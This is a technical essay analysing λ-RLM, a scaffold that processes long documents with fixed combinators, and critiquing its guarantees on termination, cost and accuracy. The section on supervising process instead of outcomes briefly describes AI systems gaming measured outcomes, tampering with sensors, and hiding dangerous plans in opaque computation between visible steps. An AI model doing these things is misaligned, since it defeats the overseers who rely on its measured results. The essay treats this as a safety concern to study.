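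That is true of the bare machine, but λ-RLM calculates its depth before it starts:

$$d = \left\lceil \log_{k}\frac{n}{\tau} \right\rceil$$

Here $n$ is the length of the document, $k$ is the number of pieces per split, and $\tau$ is the maximum length of a leaf, a piece that goes to the model without further splitting. The brackets mean rounding up. If λ-RLM repeatedly halves the 400,000-token file until no piece exceeds 50,000 tokens, the depth is 3 and there are eight leaves. A state machine can handle three levels, although a longer file would need a bigger machine. A count doesn't need nesting, because the program could cut the file into eight pieces at once and add up the results in a loop. Nesting is more useful when the model does the merging, as with eight summaries that are too long to combine in one call. But a loop can handle that too, by merging neighbouring pairs until one summary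 is left.

The other alternative is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, a developer describes the available actions, with their conditions and effects, and a planning program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as getting every parcel to the right warehouse. Roy and colleagues object that PDDL suits this kind of search better than it suits transforming data. The objection is fair, since λ-RLM looks up the plan for each task type in a table and has nothing to search for. But it isn't a reason to prefer lambda calculus to an ordinary Python function.

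They also credit fixed point combinators with removing reference errors (code that uses a name nobody has defined) and endless runs, because the model no longer has to manage function names. The model can't make these errors in λ-RLM because it doesn't write the code, and the same would be true in a Python scaffold if a developer had written and tested the recursion as a named function. The fix combinator also doesn't guarantee that the program stops. The termination proof relies on the model call halting, the other combinators halting, and every split making the pieces shorter, all of which could hold in Python.

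A total program, meaning one that halts on every input, can do the same work without fix. It only needs a counter for the remaining levels:

```
solve(0, text)     = model(text)
solve(d + 1, text) = REDUCE(merge, MAP(solve(d), SPLIT(text, k)))
```

`solve(d)` handles a piece with $d$ levels left. The counter drops by one at each level, so the recursion ends after $d$ levels with at most $k^d$ leaf calls, provided that each call and each combinator halts. If a faulty SPLIT returned the whole document as one piece, the program would still stop, but one leaf would be too long for the model.

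The argument requires a total program with bounded recursion, which a developer can write in almost any language. Lambda calculus is a good choice because it is compact and makes the program easier to reason about, and because functions that take other functions as arguments help keep the library small.

### Supervising process and not outcomes

Roy and colleagues trace their system to prompting methods that break a problem into steps, such as least-to-most prompting. The oversight argument comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, made an early case for building systems from small, understandable steps. In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun distinguish outcome-based machine learning systems, which developers optimize as a whole for good final results, from process-based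 ones, where developers break the task into steps that people can understand, and supervise each step directly.

Their example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help. The person clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each paper addresses the question, reports a randomized trial and has a low enough risk of bias. The person then discards the papers that fail and summarizes the rest. As combinators, this is a MAP and a FILTER followed by one more model call.

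A system isn't process-based just because its parts are labelled. The game-playing system MuZero has a component that looks like a model of the world, but DeepMind trained all the components together to win games, so that component doesn't have to represent the world in a way people could interpret.

Ought had two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. For some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over several decades, the outcomes arrive too late to learn from. If developers optimize a system for a measured outcome, the system may also learn to score well on the measure without achieving what it was meant to track. A sufficiently capable system might tamper with the sensors if that were easier than doing the work.

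λ-RLM has a similar structure but differs from this proposal in two respects. Ought was mainly concerned with how developers train the components, whereas λ-RLM takes existing language models as they are. Ought also allowed the system to break down tasks by itself while running, on the grounds that decomposition is one more task that people can supervise. Model-written control flow is therefore compatible with Ought's proposal, provided that someone checks it.

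Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged the main practical difficulty. Developers can almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system end to end, but this gradually destroys the separate meaning of the parts. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones. The two hoped that a process-based system could include a rule rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts. One reader asked why its maintainers would ever add such a rule when they were under pressure to improve results. Another doubted that complex modular systems are easier to understand, since the failures of a program with thousands of lines can be harder to predict than those of a system trained for a known outcome. This second objection is weaker against a library of a few combinators, but it would grow stronger if developers kept adding special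 cases.

Ought applied the idea in Elicit, an AI research assistant for reviewing scientific literature. It also released ICE, a debugger that displays the steps of a program made of many language model calls. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit with $9 million in funding. Ought sold the new company the intellectual property, most of the staff moved there, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

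### Cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, made a more ambitious proposal to build "predictably boundable systems" that reason in roughly the way people do and stay within roughly human abilities. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone understanding why "Magic". Developers were to use as little Magic as possible and record where and why they used it. Conjecture compared this to Rust, in which a programmer must write `unsafe` around code that escapes the usual memory checks.

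λ-RLM meets half of this standard. The model is the only neural part of the library, so a reader can see every place where Magic enters. But λ-RLM doesn't reduce the amount of it, because each leaf call uses an entire language model. Conjecture wanted the components themselves to be understandable and limited to human-like abilities, which would rule out most of the models that λ-RLM runs on.

Conjecture acknowledged that its path to advanced AI would be slower than the usual one. It also withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful systems. Commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that the plan had too little detail to evaluate. Some doubted that it could compete, since it resembled the hand-built AI that deep learning had overtaken. Another argued that having many components doesn't automatically make a design interpretable, and that developers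 have to demonstrate interpretability for each architecture, which applies to typed scaffolds as well.

By the end of 2024, Conjecture described its aim in terms closer to ordinary software engineering. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) define cognitive software as the kind of instructions a manager could write on paper and hand to an intern. They want developers to build, test and maintain such programs like other software, and complain that nobody can test the parts of a neural network separately. Leahy, who founded Conjecture, has since moved to ControlAI, which campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI, and now focuses on policy, according to its page on him.

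### The opaque leaf

Suppose the bus company's program reports 217 complaints. An auditor can read the program in a minute and see that it sent every letter containing the word "bus" to the model and counted the yes answers. But the auditor can't see why the model answered "no" to letter 612. If the model misjudges the letters, the total can be wrong even though the program is clear.

Steven Byrnes raised this problem in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), where he criticized the approach for confusing a plan with a hope. Developers plan how to train and run the system, but they hope that the visible steps are all that matters and that nothing dangerous happens in the opaque computation between them. Byrnes was mainly discussing a version by Holden Karnofsky, an AI safety writer, which lets the AI think unobserved for hours between steps as long as it has no contact with the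 outside world.

Ought's reason for its own version was to limit how much opaque computation happens in any one place. Less information can stay hidden in a component with little computing power and memory. In a typed scaffold, each leaf call receives one piece of the input and performs one task, so a person can check it. An auditor could draw 100 of the 1,000 letters at random, read them and check the model's verdicts. If all 100 are right, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. If a single model call read the whole file and returned "217", the auditor would have no verdicts on individual letters to check.

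This is a good answer for the letters, but not for every task. Random samples often miss rare errors. If the model misjudges only five of the 1,000 letters, a sample of 100 will miss all five about 59% of the time. Missing them hardly matters for a count, but it would if the five letters reported a brake failure. Some leaf questions are also hard to check, even when the text is short. Byrnes wrote that he would stop worrying about hidden plans if each step involved only a little opaque computation, but would then doubt that the system could do much useful work.

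A leaf in λ-RLM can still be a lot for a person to read. Roy and colleagues require only that it fit in the model's context window, and a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 320 letters. If the whole prompt fits, λ-RLM sends it to the model in a single call, so with a million-token window the bus company's entire file would be one leaf. For summaries and for questions that link several passages, the model also writes the final answer from the partial results, so checking individual pieces doesn't cover the last step. A developer who cared most about oversight would base the leaf size on how much a person can check, and accept that this takes more calls.

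An RLM can have small leaves too. The loop in the earlier example sends one letter per call, and an auditor could sample its verdicts in the same way. A typed scaffold adds to oversight by surrounding the leaves with a program that reviewers can read in advance and that stays the same from run to run.

Roy and colleagues report accuracy, latency and the number of model calls, but not whether reviewers catch more errors. The project's website, *Give LLMs recursion with rules*, says visible plans are easier to debug and explain but does not test this. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* provides some related evidence. In that work, a model trained to grade solutions from feedback on each step was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know how far this would generalize beyond mathematics, and the result concerns a model grading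 solutions, not people looking for errors in a scaffold.

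## How does a scaffold built from fixed combinators work?

λ-RLM, which Roy and colleagues published in March 2026, keeps the storage half of a recursive language model and replaces the control half. As in an RLM, the scaffold puts the prompt in a REPL variable, so the text can be longer than the model's context window. But the model never writes code for the REPL. Ordinary code chooses a program from a small library, fills in a few numbers and runs the program once.

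Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) make a similar trade in *LCM*, which describes a coding agent whose scaffold runs operations such as LLM-Map in place of loops written by the model. They compare this to programmers giving up GOTO, an instruction that can jump anywhere in a program, in favour of structured loops and branches.

### The rest of the library

SPLIT, MAP, FILTER and REDUCE, the four combinators in the bus company's program, are half of λ-RLM's library. These are the other four members:

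| Member | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| PEEK | `Text × Nat × Nat → Text` | returns the part of a string between two positions |
| CONCAT | `List Text → Text` | joins a list of strings into one |
| CROSS | `List α × List β → List (α × β)` | pairs every item of one list with every item of another |
| $\mathcal{M}$ | `Text → Text` | calls the language model |

The only neural member is $\mathcal{M}$. The rest are meant to be deterministic, and none is specific to a subject. Roy and colleagues chose them for what they do in a program, such as cutting, selecting and merging, and expect developers to add more.

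The paper's plans also use four combinators that its table of types leaves out. Judging by the names, BEST keeps the best of several answers, MERGE combines partial results such as counts, and PARSE turns the model's text into data that code can work with. The fourth is a variant of SPLIT that probably cuts at a delimiter, such as the boundary between two documents.

### One recursive term

The core of λ-RLM is a single expression:

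$$\text{fix}\left(\lambda f.\,\lambda P.\;\begin{cases} \mathcal{M}(P) & \text{if } |P| \le \tau \\ \text{REDUCE}\big(\oplus,\ \text{MAP}(f,\ \text{SPLIT}(P, k))\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}\right)$$

If the text $P$ is no longer than the leaf size $\tau$, the model answers directly. Otherwise SPLIT cuts $P$ into $k$ pieces, MAP applies the same solver to each piece, and REDUCE uses the composition operator $\oplus$ to merge the answers into one.

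The expression has the same shape as the factorial recipe, but $f$ is now a solver for shorter texts instead of smaller numbers, and the recursion stops at the leaf size instead of at 0. Because MAP applies the whole solver to each piece, not just the model, a piece that is still too long gets split again.

Suppose the bus company's file has 400,000 tokens, the leaf size is 100,000, $k$ is 2 and the composition operator is addition:

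```
solve(file)                                400,000 tokens
= solve(half 1) + solve(half 2)            200,000 tokens each
= (M(q1) + M(q2)) + (M(q3) + M(q4))        100,000 tokens each
= (60 + 52) + (48 + 57)
= 217
```

The basic SPLIT ignores where letters end, so it can cut through the middle of one. The three cuts here can damage at most three of the 1,000 letters. That hardly matters for a count, but it could matter if someone is searching for one of those three.

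The expression also leaves out the question. A leaf that contains 250 letters and no instructions would not get a useful reply, so the scaffold wraps every leaf in a prompt template for that type of task.

### From prompt to answer

A run goes through these steps:

1. The scaffold starts a REPL, stores the prompt in it and loads the library, including the function that calls the model.
2. PEEK reads the first 500 characters. The scaffold sends them to the model with the prompt's length and a menu of six task types, and the model picks one.
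3. If the whole prompt fits in the context window, the scaffold sends it to the model and returns the reply. The menu choice then goes unused, so a short prompt costs two calls instead of one.
4. If the prompt is too long, the planner looks up the plan and the composition operator for the task type, then calculates the number of pieces, the leaf size and the depth.
5. The planner estimates the cost and the number of model calls.
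6. The scaffold builds the recursive function from these values, runs it once and returns the result.

The planner is ordinary code and makes no model calls. The paper gives two conflicting rules for the number of pieces per split. In the detailed pseudocode, the planner starts from a value based on prices and adds one piece at a time while the predicted accuracy is below a target (80% in the experiments). More pieces per split can mean fewer levels of splitting, and each level lowers the predicted accuracy. The planner also stops adding pieces once a single round of splitting makes every piece short enough for the context window.

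This check is weaker than it seems because the planner always predicts a leaf's accuracy as if the leaf filled the whole context window, however short it is. With the values used earlier for context rot (a best accuracy of 0.95 and a decay factor of 0.5), the prediction for one full window is 47.5%, and no number of pieces can raise it to 80%. The planner would stop at one round of splitting and run the program anyway. Nothing in the procedure shortens the leaves further to protect them from context rot, the problem λ-RLM is supposed to solve. They get shorter only if the price rule happens to start with more pieces.

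### A worked example

Roy and colleagues trace one run on a task from OOLONG, the benchmark with long lists of trivia questions. The list has 1,000 questions and 131,000 tokens, but the model's context window holds only 32,000 tokens. The task is to compare how often two categories, "description" and "numeric value", occur in the list.

| Step | Result | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task type | aggregate | 1 |
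| Plan | 5 pieces, leaf size 26,000 tokens, one level | 0 |
| Estimate | 6 calls, $0.17 | 0 |
| SPLIT | five pieces | 0 |
| MAP | category counts for each piece | 5 |
| REDUCE | description 200, numeric value 240 | 0 |

Five is the smallest number of pieces that fits, since four pieces would have 32,750 tokens each, slightly more than the window holds. Each leaf call gets an instruction to count categories, followed by about 200 questions. The first piece yields 45 descriptions and 52 numeric values, and the last yields 33 and 42. The merging rule then adds up the five sets of counts. The final answer, that "description" is less common, is correct.

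Each leaf fills about 82% of the window, and the model has to classify and count 200 questions in a single reply. This is the same job a direct call would do, on a fifth of the text. The bus company would see a similar pattern with a window of 128,000 tokens. λ-RLM could cut the file into four pieces of 250 letters, and the auditor would have four subtotals to check instead of the 1,000 separate verdicts in the program described at the start.

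The estimate is $0.03 for each leaf call plus $0.02 for the rest. Merging is free in this run, so the $0.02 must be for the menu choice. That seems expensive for a call involving only 500 characters, compared with 26,000 tokens for a leaf. The paper's price formula could explain this, because it adds the price of an average reply, which is the same for every call, to the price of the call's input tokens. The figures fit if output is priced at almost 2 cents per call and input at about 39 cents per million tokens. In that case, the estimate includes as much for the menu choice's one-word reply as for a leaf's reply. The trace also lists a final cost of $0.17, which may be the actual bill or the estimate repeated.

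The trace omits the step that turns REDUCE's table of counts into an answer. This step has to pick the right two categories, compare them and write a sentence. The trace lists no model call for it, so ordinary code must do it, but that code would need a way to identify which categories the question was about. No combinator in the library performs this step.

The comparison at the end of the trace is also wrong. Roy and colleagues compare their $0.17 cost with the $1.12 that an ordinary RLM spent on "the same task" and got wrong. That RLM run, from the original paper by Zhang and colleagues, had a different and harder task, in which Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users and lost its finished list.

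### Six plans

The task type determines the plan. For each plan, the table shows what it does after SPLIT, a question the bus company might ask, and the number of model calls, including the menu choice, for a file cut once into four pieces.

| Task type | Example | Steps after SPLIT | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | Which letter reports a brake failure? | peek at each piece, filter, call the model, keep the best answer | up to 5 |
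| classify | What is each letter about? | call the model, join the labels | 5 |
| aggregate | How many letters complain about late buses? | call the model, merge the counts | 5 |
| pairwise | Which pairs of passengers both complained about late buses? | call the model, parse, filter, form pairs | 5 |
| summarise | What are the letters about overall? | call the model, join the summaries, call the model again | 6 |
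| multi_hop | Who manages the depot that runs the singing driver's route? | peek at each document, filter, call the model, call it again for the answer | up to 6 |

The search plan saves calls by discarding pieces before the model reads them. According to the pseudocode, the scaffold takes a preview of each piece, one tenth of the leaf size, and drops the piece if the preview fails a relevance test. For a leaf size of 100,000 tokens, the preview covers about the first 10,000. If the letter about the brake failure is equally likely to be anywhere in its piece, the preview has a one in ten chance of containing it. Otherwise, the scaffold keeps the piece only if the letters in the preview happen to pass the test. Previews work better for books or reports, where the opening often indicates what follows. The pseudocode names the test but doesn't define it, so it's hard to tell how readily it rejects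 pieces.

The six plans on the menu also don't include the exact one the paper's experiments used for questions about code repositories. That plan calls the model on every piece, without previews, and keeps the best answer.

### Forming pairs in ordinary code

The pairwise plan shows most clearly what the design gains by separating judgement from bookkeeping. It avoids a separate model call for every pair by working in two stages:

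```
pieces = SPLIT(P, k)
labels = PARSE(CONCAT(MAP(classify, pieces)))
chosen = FILTER(condition, labels)
pairs  = all (i, j) with i and j in chosen and i < j
```

The program calls the model only in the second line, to label the items in each piece, and ordinary code does everything else. If 200 passengers meet the condition, CROSS pairs each of them with all 200, including themselves, which makes 40,000 pairs. The requirement that $i < j$ removes the self-pairs and counts each remaining pair once, which leaves 19,900. The number of model calls grows with the length of the text, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chosen items, but generating the pairs takes very little computation.

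Each labelling error can cause many errors in the second stage. If the model recognizes only 180 of the 200 passengers and makes no other mistakes, the code forms 16,110 pairs, which is 81% of the correct list. One passenger included by mistake can add as many as 200 false pairs.

The pseudocode also handles only one kind of pairwise question. It tests each item on its own and then pairs everything that passes. This can find pairs of passengers who both complained about late buses, but not pairs of letters about the same incident, because that condition depends on both letters. The library could handle the second kind of question if CROSS formed the pairs first and FILTER then kept those that match. A developer would have to write that plan, because the existing one filters before pairing.

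An ordinary RLM can compute the pairs in code, although Roy and colleagues write that it has to compute them neurally. In the $1.12 run, Qwen3-Coder used Python for the pairing, but it had to generate that plan itself. λ-RLM provides the plan in advance, so weaker models get it too.

### Questions that link several documents

Answering a multi-hop question requires facts from different places. For example, to learn who manages the depot that runs the singing driver's route, someone has to find the route in a passenger's letter, then the depot in a second document, and then the manager in a third.

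The multi-hop plan filters a collection of documents, keeping each one whose first 500 characters match the question. The model then extracts evidence from each remaining document, and a final call answers the question from the combined evidence. If 20 of 1,000 documents pass the filter, the run takes 22 model calls, including the menu choice.

The filter works well when the question contains the words that identify the documents, but this question doesn't. A document that assigns route 14 to the northern depot is unlikely to mention singing, so the filter may drop it before the model reads anything. The filtering is over by the time a leaf call returns the fact that the singing driver works on route 14, and the program has no step that searches again for "route 14". A developer could add more rounds of filtering to the plan, but would have to decide in advance how many are enough.

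### Where the model still makes decisions

λ-RLM calls the model at the leaves of the recursion and also to choose the task type. In the plans for summaries and multi-hop questions, the model writes the final answer too. Roy and colleagues' claim in the introduction that λ-RLM calls the model only at the leaves is therefore too strong, as is the project website's description of the answer as deterministic composition plus neural leaves. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the synthesis steps in the paper's appendix.

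The synthesis can also happen more than once. If the scaffold splits a document into four pieces and each of those into four more, there are 16 leaves. Under the general recursive program, the model would then write four intermediate summaries and a final one. With the menu choice, that makes 22 calls, 5 of which are syntheses. A detail left out of an intermediate summary can't reappear in the final one. The model may also be used in a fourth place, the filtering for multi-hop questions, which a comment in the pseudocode describes as "mostly symbolic" without explaining the rest.

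The model never writes code, and it doesn't set the number of pieces or the leaf size. But its menu choice determines the template, the plan and the composition operator, so that call affects the run more than any other.

Suppose the bus company asks how many letters complain about late buses and the model picks the wrong type:

- With "classify", the scaffold joins the labels into a long list and never adds them up.
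- With "summarise", the last call writes a paragraph about the complaints. If the paragraph contains a total, the model has worked it out from the partial summaries.
- With "search", the filter may discard whole pieces, and BEST may return the count from a single piece. The company would read 60 instead of 217 and have no reason to suspect anything.

The program runs to the end in all three cases because no later step re-evaluates the choice. The pseudocode also has no branch for a reply that isn't on the menu.

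When Roy and colleagues forced the task type to "classify" for Qwen3-8B on OOLONG, where "aggregate" is right, the score fell from 48.3% to 41.2%. The loss is fairly mild, perhaps because the two types have similar plans. Both send every piece to the model and differ only in the template and the merging. They didn't test a mix-up with "search", which can throw text away, or report how often models choose the wrong type.

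The 500-character peek may make wrong choices more likely. In the usage example in the project's README, the prompt is a document followed by the question. The document is only five sentences long, so nearly all of the question falls within the first 500 characters. With a long document in the same format, the model in the pseudocode would see only the document's opening and would have to guess the task from that. A file of letters, for example, could suit any of the six types. The leaves have a similar problem, because after SPLIT only the last piece contains the question. Putting the question first would help the menu choice but not most of the leaves. It would be safer to store the question separately and add it to every call, as the multi-hop plan does for its final answer.

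### Are the types enforced?

λ-RLM's types could do two jobs. They could tell readers what each combinator is for, or a machine could use them to reject a faulty program before it runs. The published material shows only the first.

The README describes a Python 3.11 package in which one file, `lambda_rlm.py`, handles task detection, planning and execution. Neither the README nor the installation steps mention a type checker. Python doesn't enforce type labels on functions when it runs a program, so enforcing them takes a separate tool or explicit checks in the code. Unless that file contains such checks, the package doesn't enforce the paper's types.

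Even there, the types don't quite match. In the central expression, the solver takes text and returns text, so REDUCE needs a composition operator that merges two texts into one. But the merging rule in the worked example adds up tables of counts, and CROSS returns a list of pairs. A strict type checker would reject both as written. A simple fix is for the program to parse the model's text into data before merging, then convert the result back to text. The pairwise pseudocode does this parsing, but outside the general recursive program.

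A type checker would miss other problems. Roy and colleagues define a composition operator as deterministic, but their operator for summaries includes a model call. A checker can't detect this because `Text → Text` fits both the model and a function that removes spaces. The type also allows any reply the model might give. If a leaf returns "roughly 45 descriptions, hard to be sure", that is valid text, and PARSE has to handle it. A result type that allows for failure would make this problem visible, as with `judge` in the bus company's program.

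Most of the practical benefit may not depend on the types. *Ingest* (2026), a set of reading notes on the paper, suggests that a plainer program in an ordinary language might do almost as well with the same combinators, planner and bounded leaf calls. Judging by the README, the released software may already be close to such a program. A developer who wanted the types to be more than documentation could write the library in a language with a strict compiler, such as Haskell, or run a separate type checker on the Python code before every release.

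## Which guarantees hold?

Roy and colleagues state four theorems about λ-RLM, covering whether a run ends, what it costs, how accurate it is, and how many pieces each split should make. The termination theorem holds after small repairs, and so does most of the cost theorem. The accuracy theorem is much weaker than the conclusion they draw from it, and the theorem about the number of pieces is false for its own cost function.

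The proofs rest on five assumptions:

1. The model halts within a bounded time on any input that fits in its context window.
2. Every other combinator halts on every input and always returns the same output for the same input.
3. A longer input never costs less.
4. A longer input never raises the model's accuracy.
5. Given correct inputs, the composition operator preserves the correct answer with probability $\mathcal{A}_\oplus$.

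As before, $n$ is the document length, $k$ the number of pieces per split, $\tau$ the leaf size and $d = \lceil \log_k (n/\tau) \rceil$ the depth.

### Termination

SPLIT cuts a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ pieces of at most $\lceil n/k \rceil$ tokens. Since $k$ is at least 2, every piece is shorter than the whole, so repeated splitting eventually brings every piece down to the leaf size. Each leaf piece then goes to the model. The model call halts by the first assumption, and the merging halts by the second.

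The proof does not use types or lambda calculus. *λ_A* (2026), a typed language for describing agents, uses a counter on each loop for the same purpose as the shrinking text.

Roy and colleagues state the proof in terms of rank, the number of levels still to come, and infer that the rank falls because the pieces are shorter. That inference requires roughly even splits. If SPLIT removed only one token per level from the bus company's 400,000-token file, a run with a leaf size of 100,000 would still end, but only after 300,000 levels.

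Two situations fall outside the assumptions. A leaf that already fills the context window becomes too long once the scaffold adds the instructions. For summaries and multi-hop questions, the composition operator calls the model, which the second assumption doesn't cover. If the joined summaries are too long for the window, the first assumption doesn't cover that call either. A developer can fix both problems by keeping some of the window free and limiting the length of each summary.

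Termination is a modest guarantee. An RLM with limits on rounds and time also always stops, though possibly without an answer. λ-RLM works through its whole plan and returns an answer, which may be wrong.

### The number of model calls

The termination theorem also gives the number of model calls, which Roy and colleagues describe as exact:

$$N(n) = k^d + 1.$$

The tree has $k^d$ leaves, each of which takes one call, and the extra call is for the menu choice. Halving the bus company's file three times gives eight leaves of 50,000 tokens, so processing it takes nine calls.

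The count is exact only for plans that keep every piece and merge the answers in ordinary code. Filtering out pieces lowers the count, while merging with the model adds one call for each of the tree's $(k^d - 1)/(k - 1)$ merges. Summarising a document through 16 leaves, four to a split, therefore takes 22 calls instead of 17.

The pieces also have to reach the leaf size at the same level, and the planner's rounding can prevent this. In the detailed pseudocode, the planner sets the leaf size to $n/k$ rounded down, unless the context window is smaller. For a file of 400,001 tokens, a window of 128,000 and four pieces per split, the leaf size is 100,000. If SPLIT makes the pieces as equal as possible, one of them has 100,001 tokens, so the program splits it into four again and the run makes eight calls. The planner would have forecast five, and the theorem's formula gives 17 because it assumes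 that every piece is split again. Rounding the leaf size up would solve the problem.

### The cost bound

Let $\mathcal{C}(m)$ be the price of a model call on $m$ tokens and $\mathcal{C}_\oplus$ the price of one merge. Processing a document costs as much as processing its $k$ pieces and merging them once:

$$T(n) = k\,T(n/k) + \mathcal{C}_\oplus.$$

Each piece obeys the same equation, so substituting it into itself gives

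$$T(n) = k^2\,T(n/k^2) + (k + 1)\,\mathcal{C}_\oplus = \dots = k^d\,T(n/k^d) + (k^{d-1} + \dots + k + 1)\,\mathcal{C}_\oplus.$$

After $d$ levels every piece fits in a leaf and costs at most $\mathcal{C}(\tau)$. Because $d$ is a logarithm rounded up, the number of leaves $k^d$ is at most $nk/\tau$. Inserting this and adding up the series yields the theorem:

$$T(n) \le \frac{nk}{\tau}\,\mathcal{C}(\tau) + \frac{nk - \tau}{\tau(k-1)}\,\mathcal{C}_\oplus.$$

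Suppose input costs 40 cents per million tokens and an average reply costs 2 cents. Each of the eight 50,000-token leaves in the bus company's file then costs 4 cents, so a count costs $0.32. The bound is $0.64 because it allows for 16 leaves. For a summary, the model also has to merge short summaries two at a time. If each merge costs about 2 cents, the seven merges bring the total to roughly $0.46, against a bound of about $0.94. The menu choice, which the equation omits, adds about 2 cents.

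The derivation is sound, but the planner doesn't use it. The planner counts one merge per level instead of one per split, so it would count three merges for the summary and estimate the cost at about $0.38. The two methods give the same result when there is only one level, as in the trace that Roy and colleagues published.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses the price of an average reply, so it predicts the typical bill but doesn't limit it. If one leaf writes ten times as much as usual, the count costs $0.50 instead of $0.32. To get a limit, the developer has to cap the length of replies and use that cap in the formula. With a cap at ten times the average, the eight leaves can cost at most $1.76. The company can rely on this figure and still knows it before the run.

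### When every leaf has to be right

The accuracy theorem starts from the worst case, in which one wrong leaf spoils the answer. If each leaf is right with probability $\mathcal{A}(\tau)$ and the leaves are independent, then all of them are right with probability $\mathcal{A}(\tau)^{k^d}$. Roy and colleagues multiply this by $\mathcal{A}_\oplus^d$ for the merging and get

$$\mathcal{A}_{\lambda\text{-RLM}}(n) \ge \mathcal{A}(\tau)^{nk/\tau} \cdot \mathcal{A}_\oplus^d.$$

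For a fixed leaf size, the first exponent grows in proportion to the length of the document, so the bound falls exponentially with length. Yet Roy and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls only as a power law, $n^{-c}$, and contrast this with the exponential decline of a direct call.

The mistake is in one line of the proof sketch, which rewrites the leaf term as $(n/\tau)^{\log_k \mathcal{A}(\tau)}$. This expression equals $\mathcal{A}(\tau)^{\log_k(n/\tau)}$, and the logarithm in the exponent is the number of levels. The number of leaves has silently turned into the number of levels. For leaves that are right 95% of the time and two pieces per split, the difference is enormous:

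| Levels | Leaves | Chance that all leaves are right | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.000000000004 | 0.63 |

The merging term has the same flaw. A binary tree with six levels has 63 merges, but the term includes only six. If each merge independently preserves the answer 99% of the time, all 63 succeed with probability 0.53, whereas six succeed with probability $0.99^6$, or 0.94.

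The error also affects the planner, which checks an accuracy estimate with one factor per level against its 80% target. Suppose each of the five leaves in the published trace were right 95% of the time, independently of the others. With one level and faultless merging, the estimate would be 95% and pass, but the chance that all five leaves are right would be about 77%, which is below the target.

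Corrected, the worst-case bound can't show that splitting beats a direct call. Under the decay formula that Roy and colleagues use for context rot, a direct call has accuracy $\mathcal{A}_0\,\rho^{\,n/K}$. Cutting the document into $N$ equal leaves gives each leaf a smaller exponent, but multiplying the leaves together restores the original one:

$$\big(\mathcal{A}_0\,\rho^{\,n/(NK)}\big)^{N} = \mathcal{A}_0^{N}\,\rho^{\,n/K} \le \mathcal{A}_0\,\rho^{\,n/K}.$$

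With $\mathcal{A}_0 = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.5$ and a window of 128,000 tokens, the formula gives a direct call on the bus company's file an accuracy of 10.9%. (The file wouldn't fit in the window, but the formula still gives a value for inputs that long.) Four leaves of 100,000 tokens each have an accuracy of 55%, and the probability that all four are right is 9.3%.

A lower bound of 4% does not show that λ-RLM is less accurate than a direct call. Its actual accuracy could still be 90%, because in many tasks the final answer can be right even when a leaf is wrong. In the published trace, several leaves could have miscounted by a few questions without changing which category was more common.

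When every step does matter, the product can be a realistic forecast. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied the previous result by one number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The model's error rate on a single step was 4.9%, so the product rule predicts that 44.8% of chains come out right, and 51 of 100 did. Leaves in λ-RLM run in parallel, so an error in one doesn't affect the others, but an exact total is still wrong if one leaf is wrong and nothing cancels the error.

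### Are leaf errors independent?

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind exponential bounds of this kind: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing repairs an error later. λ-RLM's design largely satisfies the third, because ordinary code merges whatever the leaves return and no later step rereads the text.

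Independence is harder to defend. Roy and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the leaves cover separate parts of the document, but the same model reads all of them with the same instructions. If the model takes "late" to exclude buses that never came, it will make that mistake in every leaf. Shared mistakes like this improve the worst case, because if the leaves were always right or wrong together, all 64 would be right 95% of the time.

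In principle, dependence between errors could also hurt. Without assumptions about how errors relate, five leaves that are each correct 95% of the time are all correct at least 75% of the time, and 64 such leaves have no guarantee at all. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition that would repair the proof. It requires each step to succeed with at least a certain probability given that all earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the same product without assuming independence. For λ-RLM, this means assuming that the model is at least 95% reliable on each leaf when all earlier leaves were correct, which is easier to believe than full independence.

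### Where splitting does help

Part of the accuracy theorem still holds. If a task consists of separate questions, each answered by one leaf, and merging only collects the answers, then each answer is right with probability $\mathcal{A}(\tau)$. The length of the document does not affect this probability, because each leaf receives only its own part.

Here short leaves improve accuracy even under the decay formula. For a question about a single letter, with the same values as before, the formula gives an accuracy of 10.9% for a direct call, 55% for a leaf of 100,000 tokens and 90% for a leaf of 10,000. In the worst case above, the extra leaves cancelled this gain because their accuracies were multiplied together, which does not happen here.

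The guarantee applies to each answer, not to the whole set. With 1,000 letters and 95% accuracy, the company should expect about 50 wrong labels and has practically no chance of an error-free list. Roy and colleagues blur this distinction by listing the result among their scaling laws as the accuracy of the system.

A count built from such labels can also be biased. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 letters complain about late buses, and the model misjudges 5% of complaints and 5% of other letters. On average, it finds 190 of the real complaints and adds 40 false ones, for a total of 230, which is 15% too high. The average relative error would be the same for 100,000 letters with the same mix.

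These guarantees depend on what a leaf does. One leaf in the trace has roughly 200 labels. For a 95% chance that all of them are right, the model has to get each one right 99.97% of the time, if the labels are independent. Assuming 95% leaf accuracy therefore requires much more of the model when the leaves are big, so the assumption is less cautious than it sounds.

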